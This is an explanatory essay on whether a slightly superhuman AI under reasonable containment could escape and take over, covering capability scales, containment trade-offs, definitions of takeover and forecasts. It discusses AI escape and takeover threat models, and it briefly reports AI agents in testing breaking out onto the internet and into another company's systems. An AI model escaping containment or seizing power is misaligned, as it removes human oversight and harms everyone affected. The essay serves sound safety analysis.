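# Could a minimally superhuman AI take over from a contained deployment?

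## What is the question, and why ask about a minimal superintelligence?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which an artificial intelligence gains control over humanity's future and people can no longer reverse it. Much of the classic writing on the subject concerns a machine so superior to people that they would have almost no chance of stopping it. A more modest thought experiment supposes an AI that is only somewhat more able than the best humans. It runs on today's computers, and its developer has secured it reasonably well and monitors what it does. If this AI wanted to take over, would it probably succeed?

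### The parts of the thought experiment

Superintelligence, in roughly the sense that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made standard, is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all domains that matter. The AI in the thought experiment is only minimally superhuman, meaning just past the best humans, or the best human groups, in the abilities that decide conflicts. Calling it a "minimal superintelligence" is therefore convenient but slightly inaccurate. "Just past" is also hard to define, since a machine may be far ahead of people in one ability and behind them in another.

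When an AI is deployed, people give it tasks, read its answers, run the code it writes and sometimes act on its advice. An AI sealed off from all human contact could hardly take over anything, but nobody would pay to run it. Every proposal for confining an AI involves this trade-off, because restrictions that make the system safer also make it less useful. Systems that only answer questions lose less usefulness this way than systems that have to act in the world.

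Containment means the limits on the AI's access, communication and computing power, and the monitoring that enforces them. "Reasonable" containment is roughly what a careful company would do while still running a business, so it falls well short of perfect.

An AI's escape from containment is a separate event from a takeover, in which humans lose control of the world. An AI has escaped when it operates outside its developer's control, for instance on computers that the developer does not know about. It may still be weak, because people can search for it and cut off its computing power, and they continue to govern the world. An AI might also conceivably gain power without escaping, through its influence inside the organisation that runs it. An estimate of how likely one event is therefore does not settle how likely the other is.

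Self-improvement complicates the question further, because an AI that can make itself, or a successor it directs, more capable may not stay minimally superhuman for long. It could win with the abilities it already has, or it could hold out long enough to become much stronger. The second kind of victory would depend far more on how fast AI research can go than on what a slightly superhuman AI can do in a conflict. To learn what a slightly superhuman AI can do, we therefore have to consider a version of the case in which self-improvement is impossible.

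Assuming that all this happens on today's computers, in something like today's world, is a simplification. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) that the first superintelligent agent won't arrive in the present world, because somewhat weaker AIs will have come first and their labour will already have changed security, monitoring and much else. A thought experiment can leave out these changes to keep the contest clear, but a forecast has to account for them.

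### Why assume the wish?

The question is whether a minimally superhuman AI would be able to take over. People who disagree about whether AI systems would ever have that goal can still discuss what would happen if one did. Similarly, an engineer rating a safe assumes that a burglar wants what is inside, regardless of how many burglars are in the neighbourhood.

Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, from option control, which shapes what it is in a position to do. Assuming that the AI wants to take over means assuming that motivation control has failed completely and asking how much option control can achieve by itself. Carlsmith thinks that writers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, spend too much time on such extreme cases. Societies prevent crime partly by making it hard and partly by teaching children that it is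 wrong, and neither method has to be enough by itself. The objection is fair as a point about policy. It also means that any answer to the thought experiment can only be a probability conditional on a hostile AI.

The assumption depends on several conditions. In an earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith lists the conditions that must hold for an AI to rationally try to take over the world, and groups them under agency, goals and incentives.

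The conditions of agency concern planning. The AI must be able to search through possible plans and choose among them, and its behaviour in the case at hand must come from that process. A language model may be able to plan and still produce a given piece of text without planning. The AI must also stick to its plan long enough to carry it out. Finally, its search must include plans for takeover, so it must know enough about the world and its own place in it to see that such plans exist.

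The AI's goals must include bringing about some outcome in the world, because power is useful chiefly as a means to outcomes. Those goals must also extend far enough into the future for a takeover to succeed and then help achieve that outcome. An assistant that cares only about delivering a cup of coffee within five minutes would have no use for a takeover that took longer than that.

Incentives are more involved. Here the AI compares its best plan for takeover with the best thing it could do otherwise, and Carlsmith names five factors that enter the comparison:

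- how satisfied the AI would be with the harmless alternative;
- how much it values the world it would control after success;
- how strongly it objects to the things it would have to do on the way;
- how likely it thinks success is;
- how bad it would find a failed attempt.

Saying that the AI "wants to take over" assumes that it has the agency and the goals, and that it finds the prize attractive enough, and its scruples weak enough, to make the attempt. The chance of success remains open, but ability and motive are harder to separate than the comparison with the safe suggests, because a rational AI considers its chance of success when deciding whether to try. If its prospects were poor, it might settle for the harmless alternative or wait for a better moment, and the thought experiment would describe an attempt that such an AI would never make.

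This matters more for a minimally superhuman AI than for an overwhelmingly superhuman one. Carlsmith reconstructs the classic argument for AI risk, as found in Bostrom and in much of the work of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and finds that it depends on the premise that some AIs could take over very easily and by a wide variety of methods. Given that premise, even a weak motive is enough, because a small benefit from ruling the world would outweigh the negligible effort and risk of taking over. An AI that objects to one method could also choose another. In Bostrom's example, an AI given the task of making at least one paperclip takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists, which would be absurd unless takeover were extremely easy.

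Taking over would involve sacrifice and risk for an AI only slightly better than people. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to spend the coming week with family and also wants to make one paperclip. If being more certain of the paperclip required a month-long campaign of conquest away from home, that person would stay home and accept a little doubt. An AI with mixed motives and uncertain odds could reason the same way. Assuming that the AI wants to take over therefore concedes more to the pessimist in the minimal case than it would for a far more capable AI. Even if a minimally superhuman AI were found to be able to win, a good part of the argument for danger would still have to be made.

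### What hangs on the minimal case

The question matters in practice because it bears on whether there will be a period when people can use and study superhuman systems without their safety depending entirely on those systems' good intentions. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), calls this zone of development a "sweet spot". In it, the most advanced AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically, for example by doing alignment research, strengthening computer security or watching for AIs that have escaped their controls, but the countermeasures in place leave them no real option of disempowering humanity. One strategy is to reach this zone, stay there as long as possible and have the AIs work on making their successors safe.

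How capable an AI must be to defeat humanity affects how far developers can safely learn from experiments. If only a vastly superior AI could do it, developers could run systems that exceed the best people, see some of them misbehave, and learn from their failed attempts. But if a slightly superior AI could do it, even from inside reasonable containment, safe experimentation may end about where superhuman ability begins. Every experiment past that point would rely on the AI choosing not to take over when it could, and developers might have no chance to recover from their first serious misjudgement.

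Carlsmith calls the position that AIs able to help radically will already be able to take over the "no sweet spot view". He neither endorses nor dismisses it, and notes that AIs might even become able to disempower people before they can help them radically. Even if a sweet spot exists, it may be so narrow that developers pass through it very quickly, or people may be unable to get useful safety work out of AIs that are capable of doing it. But better countermeasures widen the sweet spot, and AI labour can help to build them, so the point at which an AI becomes able to take over depends on what people do as well as on the AI.

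Others doubt that development will come in stages distinct enough for such a plan. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), considers the proposal to build an AI that is expert or superhuman at AI research, have it solve alignment, and only then deploy general AI. Barak favours using AI for safety research, but he expects no single moment when general AI arrives and, in general, no clear gap in time between levels of capability. If he is right, developers may pass the "minimally superhuman" point without noticing, and some of the systems people are studying could themselves be dangerous.

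The same issue divides the pessimists from some of their critics. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published *The Problem*. It describes human extinction as the default outcome unless governments halt development, and puts the research leadership's estimate above 90% without an aggressive near-term policy response. One commenter, responding on the forum LessWrong, objected that the argument assumes very fast progress without saying so, and therefore leaves out steps it needs. Even supposing that two years with roughly human-level AIs would almost certainly not be enough to solve the problem, the commenter thought that an argument that skipped those years would be missing something important. The objection does not show that this period would be safe, but it does show that the disagreement is about whether the first superhuman systems could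 be beaten, since someone who expects them to win has almost no such period to argue about.

### How the question arose

People have considered how to control superior machines for nearly as long as computers have existed. In 1951, Alan Turing imagined keeping thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but expected people to feel humbled even so (quoted in Wilks, 2019). The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. By the early 1990s, confinement itself was in dispute. Eric Drexler held that people could confine superhuman devices and use their results safely. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked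 readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly, and argued that over years of their own time they would surely find a way out. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like this prisoner's, which is faster than a person's but no cleverer. His example is an early version of the minimal case, though a millionfold speed advantage is hardly minimal, and the argument is much weaker at a factor of ten.

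Yudkowsky tried a more direct demonstration in 2002, playing a confined AI in text conversations with two volunteers who had the power to release it. According to a mailing-list exchange that July, he talked his way out both times and kept the conversations secret. He describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) then brought the subject to a wide audience, focusing on an AI far enough ahead of the rest of civilisation for complete world domination.

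Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, described an AI closer to present technology in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to the *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the second of the book's three parts is a science-fiction story of how disaster might happen, offered as an example, not a prediction. Sable, the AI in the story, has a few abilities that models lacked at the time. The video channel AI in Context made Sable more like a scaled-up language model in its retelling, and its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that a risky scenario does not necessarily require major breakthroughs in design.

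The question became practical in 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order that may lead to a "kill switch" for AI. Anyone who designs or relies on such a switch needs to know roughly how capable an AI can be before the switch can no longer stop it.

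## What counts as minimally superhuman?

Before asking whether an AI could defeat its controls, we need to say how capable it is, and "superhuman" is a loose description. It covers both a chess program that narrowly beats the world champion and a pocket calculator. The thought experiment concerns an AI slightly more capable than the best people, so it matters where that threshold lies and which people and abilities we compare.

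### A scale of relative ability

Some writers on AI safety use an eight-level scale to rank a machine against people in one domain at a time. Most of the levels have examples from computer chess.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The machine can do nothing that its operators cannot do | Computer chess in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker than its operators, but capable of surprising moves | Computer chess in 1986 |
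| Par-human | Wins some contests and loses others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally able people | Computer chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Computer chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its play | Computer chess around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Far beyond the human level, or winning in ways that shock experts | Computer arithmetic; computer Go in 2017 |
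| Optimal | Perfect play | Computer draughts (checkers) in 2007 |

By 2006 chess programs always beat human players, but a person and a program playing together (a "centaur") could still hold their own against a program playing alone until around 2016. For about ten years, then, programs that no human could beat still benefited from human advice. An AI at that stage might overlook things that its opponents notice, whereas people facing an efficient AI would have to assume that it had already seen every opportunity they could see.

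A strongly superhuman machine outperforms people by a wide margin, which is possible only in domains where human performance is far below the best possible. Computers do arithmetic billions of times faster than people. Top Go players used to think they were one or two handicap stones short of perfect play, but after the program AlphaGo appeared, they thought the gap was more likely three or four. A machine that far ahead may win from a much worse starting position, or act before people can react.

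The levels do not always come in this order. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so an optimal program for that game is not superhuman. A program can also be strongly superhuman without being efficient, if it has odd weak spots that a good human player can see.

On this scale, a minimally superhuman AI sits at the lower edge of "superhuman". It would win an even contest, but in the thought experiment its opponents control the computers it runs on and can watch what it does. As a rough comparison, *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, estimates that a chess computer could not beat the human champion if it started without its queen. Programs may be able to overcome larger handicaps now, but a given lead in skill still makes up for only a limited disadvantage.

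The same essay also argues that small leads can matter, because differences in skill multiply across the layers of complex work. A programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary, and who takes twice as long over each step, needs four times as long for the whole project. A slightly better planner could therefore get much better results, at least where skill limits the speed of the work. Often the limit is something else. A crane operator can work no faster than the crane, and an AI researcher has to wait for expensive training runs.

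### Speed, numbers and quality

An AI can also be ahead of humans in different ways, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence, such as Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner, does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do work that other animals cannot.

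The forms are good at different things. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner. A collective needs work it can divide, and it loses time to communication. The guide suggests that a single fast mind could generally do whatever a comparable collective could, except perhaps where a variety of knowledge and approaches helps.

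Bostrom calls the tasks that a form of superintelligence can do by itself its direct reach. All three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others. If the AI in the thought experiment cannot improve itself or make a successor, it has only its direct reach, so the form of its advantage matters a good deal.

Commenters on the guide disagreed about how much adding researchers speeds up science. One estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. On that view, adding more researchers achieves almost nothing, and a million copies of an AI would be far less useful than their number suggests. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. One of them doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank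 to its size in the 1700s.

Bostrom had much larger advantages in mind than the minimal case allows. According to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, he defines the collective form as one that "vastly outstrips" every existing cognitive system in many general domains. A minimally superhuman AI would be a modest version of one or more of the forms. On today's computers, its speed and the number of its copies would also depend on how much computing power it could use, which containment limits.

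### Comparison with large organisations

No one would be fighting this AI alone, so the best human groups may be a fairer standard than the best individuals. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), reserves the term artificial superintelligence (ASI) for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Its example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as in a whole research field or a large corporation, working on a single problem for ten years. An ASI would reliably do better and finish perhaps ten times sooner.

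The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010. Without a fixed date, the standard would keep rising, because better tools make people more capable. In the extreme case, people could match any ASI by building one and giving it the task.

The report also considers a definition under which a system is an ASI if a large group of humans could add virtually nothing to its performance. This extends the chess players' "efficient" level to every kind of task. Genewein and colleagues prefer their first definition. The alternative sets a higher bar, possibly much higher, and could suggest that people had become obsolete even though getting results that people find worthwhile would still require human involvement.

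They do not try to draw sharp boundaries. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean human-level AI, with roughly the ability of a median person on most cognitive tasks. A system at expert level across a broad range of tasks would fall between AGI and ASI, though they accept that it could also be called a form of superintelligence. This approach is based on the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. The score treats intelligence as a continuum, so the exact position of a threshold matters little for their purposes. For a question about takeover, though, an average over all tasks is a coarse measure, because two systems could have the same score while only one of them was good at winning conflicts.

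Their ASI is well beyond minimally superhuman, since it far outperforms human organisations at nearly everything. But the 2010 baseline slightly overstates its advantage, because the people guarding a real system would have the technology of their own day, including other AIs.

### Strategically superhuman agents

Many of a large organisation's abilities are useless in a struggle for power. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay about which AI milestones deserve attention, proposes tracking "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at taking effective action in the real world. The essay describes the skills involved as those of outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen. Such people accurately predict what individuals and groups will do, persuade and manipulate others, delegate, build coalitions, and plan and gather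 resources over years while adapting to events.

An AI could have these skills and still be bad at many other things. If it could not solve a Rubik's cube by hand, for example, it could pay or persuade someone else to do it. The essay predicts that existential risk from AI agents will not begin before AI systems are strategically human-level, but will probably begin soon after, whether or not those systems count as AGI. It also concedes that this threshold is as vague as the alternatives.

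Readers raised two objections in the comments. One was that the threshold rises as AI tools make human groups more capable, so in principle people might stay ahead indefinitely. The author accepted this but did not place much hope in it, because AI systems could adopt most of the methods people use to strengthen themselves, except changes to human bodies such as brain–computer interfaces.

The other objection was that humanity has surely not lost the moment someone runs a small agent on a laptop with little money, even if the agent lacks compatible goals or any particular limits. The author answered that such an agent does not meet the definition, which is about what an agent can achieve in its actual situation. An AI sealed inside a simulated world, for example, has no strategic power, however well it reasons. The reader was only partly satisfied, and thought that even the most capable human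 groups are not very powerful without resources, though an AI with better strategy and $10 billion could do "a fair bit of damage".

Including resources in the definition makes sense for a warning sign, because an AI that meets it is dangerous whatever mix of skill, money and access got it there. But the definition works badly as a premise for the thought experiment. If containment is effective, the AI can achieve little, so by definition it is not strategically superhuman and the case never arises. An AI that is strategically superhuman despite its containment can already achieve more than any human group, which mostly answers whether it could take over. Almost the only question left is whether it could also defeat many groups acting together, when people start with nearly all the world's wealth, weapons and public offices. Other thresholds based on outcomes, such as Ryan Greenblatt's "takeover-capable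 AI", raise a similar difficulty.

"Minimally superhuman" is more useful as a description of skill alone, meaning how the AI would do against the best human groups if both had the same money, access and time. Treating the AI's actual resources separately lets one ask how much difference containment makes.

### Uneven ability and the systems of 2026

Current models are also uneven in skill, exceeding people in many respects and falling short in others. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. A system that had only just caught up with people in its weakest important skill would probably be far ahead in several others.

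A weakness matters less if the AI can compensate for it. Grandmasters probably still had better intuition than the first chess programs to beat them, but the programs made up for it by searching many more moves. However, people later found blind spots in Go programs that could beat the best professionals, and intermediate players could win by exploiting them. An AI attempting a takeover would be similarly vulnerable if its opponents discovered a blind spot in time.

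Mathematics shows how capable AI has become in its strongest areas. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It is one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

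These are successes at answering well-defined questions. The mathematician Terence Tao thinks AI is pretty good at providing and verifying proofs, one of several stages in solving a problem (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). In his August 2026 essay *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, the philosopher Toby Ord found very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields. No machine can do this by trying every possible statement, because there are more statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than particles in the observable universe. Researchers also lack good benchmarks for asking questions, so they lack a good signal for training the skill. Patel instead stresses that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that skill.

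AI has reached the superhuman level on many well-posed problems, since it has found proofs that the best mathematicians could not. It is still disputed whether AI is also efficient. Ord notes a debate over whether mathematics will have a long centaur period, in which the best proofs need contributions from both humans and machines.

Household chores are near the other end of the scale. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* gave language models control of a simulated humanoid. Each model practised each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with only its notes and code from practice. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor belt. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack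 in 90 attempts, and no model left any laundry in the washing machine.

Results from real robots are similar. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test of sixteen tasks with two-armed robots, each repeated thirty times. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier. It also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed in that test. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the evaluation company Playground, reports rapid progress on five benchmarks. In August the best system available could do a quarter of the tasks reliably, meaning at least four times out of five, and by November the best could do 43% of them. However, robots are still slow, and most of the real-robot tasks remain unsolved. AI is still worse than an ordinary adult at much physical work, such as loading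 a dishwasher, though this may change soon.

The list of strategic skills includes neither proofs nor laundry. An AI with people working for it might not need good robots at first, and brilliance at proofs is little evidence that it could hold a coalition together. A weakness in learning from experience may matter more. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, rejects the idea that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, and argues that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. A plan that runs for years and has to change as people react to it would depend heavily on such learning.

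### When stronger systems may arrive

Forecasts of when AI will lose these weaknesses moved much earlier in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. A superhuman AI researcher exists roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. If nobody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount, they expect the superhuman researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that the top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

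Their main reason is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. Even the most aggressive version of their earlier model had put the chance of reaching that pace by November below 4%. Their new methods give arrival dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. Agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several start from the same estimate about one company. That estimate is also uncertain, as METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

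Others use different thresholds. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance, on the current path, of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This forecast concerns power as well as skill, and it depends on what resources people let the AI have.

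Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI researchers can keep making AI much better with a fixed stock of computing power and little new data from the world. Kokotajlo thinks this feedback would probably speed up progress a great deal, while Erdil finds the evidence too weak for such confidence. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI-controlled robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027. Ord, too, told Robert Wiblin in July 2026, before the autumn's results, that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

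None of these dates is for minimally superhuman AI in the sense that matters here. Such a system could arrive before the top-expert-dominating AI, because it could surpass the best human groups at strategy while remaining worse than top experts at surgery or carpentry. It could also arrive later, because beating individual experts is easier than beating well-run organisations. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* raises one possible cause of delay. An AI that improved itself very quickly would have to learn about people mostly from records rather than real-time interaction, which might not be enough to make it strategically superhuman. The essay considers this unlikely but does not rule it out.

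## What must be specified before the question has an answer?

Whether an AI could take over depends on where it starts and who opposes it, as well as on how capable it is. In 2014 MIRI's *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* asked the public how an AI might take over the world, and set only a few conditions. The AI would begin on a computer connected to the internet and end up controlling substantial physical resources or manufacturing capacity. MIRI preferred answers that relied on technology ordinary scientists would expect within fifteen years.

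Some readers complained that this left too much open. One asked how fast the AI's internet connection was and whether the AI was 25 megabytes or 25 petabytes, a billionfold difference. Another wanted at least two pages on the available technology, the AI's energy and computing needs, and its motives, and thought that without them MIRI was just asking for scary stories. A third imagined the same exercise in 1920, with an AI that takes over the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone better than any human clerk. Machines did become that good at arithmetic, but anyone could buy one. Anyone writing a scenario in which an AI has new technology therefore has to specify whether its opponents have it too.

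MIRI wanted ideas, so vague conditions did little harm. Vagueness matters more when people estimate how likely a takeover is, because two people can give very different numbers just because they imagined different situations.

### Writing out the conditions

The claim that a minimally superhuman AI would take over can be written as a conditional probability:

P(takeover within time T | ability, computing resources, access, safeguards, defenders' response, rule on self-improvement) ≥ p

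In words, given everything after the vertical bar, the chance that the AI takes over within time T is at least p. The formula is meant to help explain the question. Nobody could calculate an answer with it, because no one has measured its terms and they affect one another. For example, a safeguard that stops one AI may not stop a slightly better one. The probability is a degree of belief, because no one can run the experiment many times and count the takeovers. The thought experiment also assumes that the AI tries to take over, a condition the formula omits.

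Ability here means skill alone, although the definition of a "strategically superhuman" agent also includes resources. Computing resources limit how many copies of the AI can run, and how fast. Access covers the information it can read, the systems it can change and the people it can communicate with.

Safeguards and the defenders' response are easy to confuse. Safeguards are in place before anything goes wrong, and include restrictions, monitoring and rules about which actions a person must approve. The response is what people do once they suspect something. A company can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, it might have excellent monitoring but hesitate for a week over an alarm because a shutdown would drive away customers. Governments, other companies and other AIs may also take part in the response.

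Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains why the formula needs these terms as well as ability. Whether an AI's bid for power succeeds depends on both its absolute capability and the strength of the constraints and opposition it faces. Skill at hacking, for example, matters only relative to the defences in place at the time. Carlsmith also warns against treating "better than human" as "arbitrarily capable", an easy mistake when nobody has specified how capable the AI is.

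The rule on self-improvement determines whether the AI may change its own weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), train a successor, or direct others in doing so. Even a strict rule leaves some cases unclear, since an AI with fixed weights may still write itself better tools or keep useful notes. Carlsmith points out that becoming more capable can take computing power, data, and trial and error, as well as skill at AI research. Allowing self-improvement may therefore make little difference to an AI that lacks these.

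Finally, p is how likely a takeover must be for the answer to be yes. For "it would probably succeed", p must be more than one half. Someone deciding whether to deploy the AI would care about much smaller values. A one-in-ten chance of takeover would make running the AI a terrible gamble, even though the AI would probably fail.

We can still give a meaningful probability if we leave one of the conditions out, but it will be an average over the possibilities. Suppose two people agree that an AI would have a 70% chance of taking over from weak containment and a 10% chance from strong containment (these numbers are invented). The first thinks that 80% of deployments have weak containment, so her average is 58%. The second thinks that only 20% do, so his average is 22%. They agree about what the AI could do in each case, but they disagree about whether it would "probably" succeed because they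 disagree about how careful companies are.

### Which outcomes count

"Takeover" needs defining too. One reader of MIRI's request suggested a conservative economic test, under which an AI has taken over the world once it captures about 25% of the world's annual output. The reader compared this to directly employing one person in four. The test is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure control. An AI could capture that much while obeying the law, or gain lasting political or military control with a much smaller share.

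Other definitions start from what people lose. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides outcomes into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects every country, while bounded loss of control falls short of that. Deviation does not count as loss of control, though some contained cases may be an early warning of something worse. On this scale, an escape that people can still put right is far from strict loss of control, even if it does great damage first.

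Strict loss of control is close to takeover, but people could lose control without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI, as it replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and government, could gradually weaken the means by which people keep these systems serving them, such as voting and consumer choice. This may be just as bad for people, but the question here is about one hostile AI in containment.

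In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales uses "takeover" only for cases in which AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. He concludes that whether people would lose power if AI systems gained it depends on the kind of power.

One kind of power is power over others, the ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. In Bales's example, a basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players have agreed to this and benefit from it, so they are not disempowered. When power over people is illegitimate, Bales calls the result domination. Another kind is the power to do things, such as finding food and shelter and building a good life. Bales calls the loss of this power incapacitation. The third form of disempowerment, disenfranchisement, is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

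One party can gain the power to do things without anyone else losing it, whereas domination always leaves someone dominated. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while everyone else becomes healthier. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about the power to do things, because that helps with almost any goal. Showing that people would lose out therefore takes a further argument. Bales thinks this could happen in several ways, for example if AI systems took scarce resources or saw people as a threat, but he concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI.

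Takeover here means irreversible control over humanity's future, so it is closest to permanent disenfranchisement. People might still live comfortably afterwards, as they can under a mild dictator. An AI could dominate many people for a while without ever gaining control of civilisation, and that would not count as takeover in this sense.

Bales also says that the argument that an AI would seek power over people is strongest for AIs of intermediate capability, a range he calls the "Goldilocks zone". A weak AI could not gain such power, while a vastly superior one might have no use for human labour and little to fear from human resistance. A minimally superhuman AI plausibly falls within the zone. But using force would be risky for such an AI, since people would fight back with whatever AIs they still controlled, and it might get more of what it wanted through trade. Bales allows that the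 zone may not exist, if any AI able to dominate people would be too capable to need them.

Extinction, the subject of much of the public debate, is another distinct outcome. Bales describes two links between it and disenfranchisement. If AI systems that don't care about people made the important decisions, humanity would lose one of its main protections against extinction. And if humanity died out, it would almost certainly have no further influence. But an AI could rule over living people indefinitely, and a disaster that killed everyone and left no AI in charge would not be a takeover. An estimate of the chance of extinction is therefore not an estimate of the chance of takeover.

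Nobody can observe within a day or a year that a change is permanent. So whichever outcome we choose, "takeover within time T" has to mean that by time T people have lost the ability to reverse what has happened, whether or not they know it. We must also say whether T limits how long the AI runs or how soon the takeover must be complete. An AI that ran for one day might start something that ended in a takeover two years later. If T is one day, this counts as a takeover under the first meaning but not the second.

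### Takeover-capable AI and the question of delay

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed a threshold that accounts for how people could respond. Greenblatt calls an AI takeover-capable if plausible interventions on known human-controlled institutions within a few months would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. An AI running out of control inside OpenAI would be dangerous but not takeover-capable if outsiders could still defeat it by making the company improve its security. An AI would also qualify if a group of people could use it to seize power almost at once and then resist any intervention. That would be a takeover by people, so the threshold is slightly wider than the thought experiment needs.

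Greenblatt offered this wording after a reader criticised an earlier version, which assumed that no other actor had powerful AI. The reader thought existing systems might already meet that definition. If a leading AI company or a rival of the United States were somehow the only actor with powerful AI, it would gain a huge advantage as it built better AI, and one might reasonably give it more than a 25% chance of taking over if it wanted to. But most of that chance would come from the assumed monopoly, and very little from what the AI could do. The reader suggested requiring that the AI itself have more than a 25% chance of taking over. The AI could have human help, or manipulate people who believed they were using it, but it would have to hold the power in the end.

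The reader also questioned Greenblatt's new wording, asking what plausible intervention could stop China from having more than a 25% chance of takeover if no other country could build powerful AI. The reader argued that China could eventually develop its own supply chains and move its factories and data centres underground, so either delaying a takeover had to count as preventing it, or "plausible" had to include some extremely costly measures. Greenblatt answered that delay should count, and was trying to identify the point at which even aggressive intervention by many parties might come too late.

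The formula avoids some of this trouble because it has a fixed time limit. If defenders hold an AI off for a year, it has not taken over within a year, whatever happens afterwards. But the delay is worth far more if people use it to build better defences than if they carry on as before.

The 25% threshold also shows why p has to be stated. An AI with a 30% chance of taking over would count as "takeover-capable", even though it would fail more than twice as often as it succeeded. Nobody should deploy such an AI carelessly, but the label does not imply that it would probably take over.

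The reader had also proposed comparing two futures instead of using a fixed threshold. In one, AI developers immediately become good at judging which models are too dangerous to deploy. In the other, they become equally good six months later. If the delay at least doubled the risk of an AI-assisted takeover, today's models would count as dangerous. Greenblatt agreed that the notion of takeover-capable AI was problematic but found such comparisons even harder to reason about. The comparison would also measure the risk from a whole generation of models, whereas the thought experiment is about one AI.

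In Bostrom's classic scenario, a single AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world completely. Carlsmith's 2025 essay on power-seeking treats this as the extreme case of "global vulnerability conditions", in which humanity keeps its power only because AIs choose not to seek it, because people's active efforts to restrict the AIs succeed, or both. A contained AI with a substantial but uncertain chance of taking over would create these conditions even if its advantage were far from decisive.

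### Some containment or every containment?

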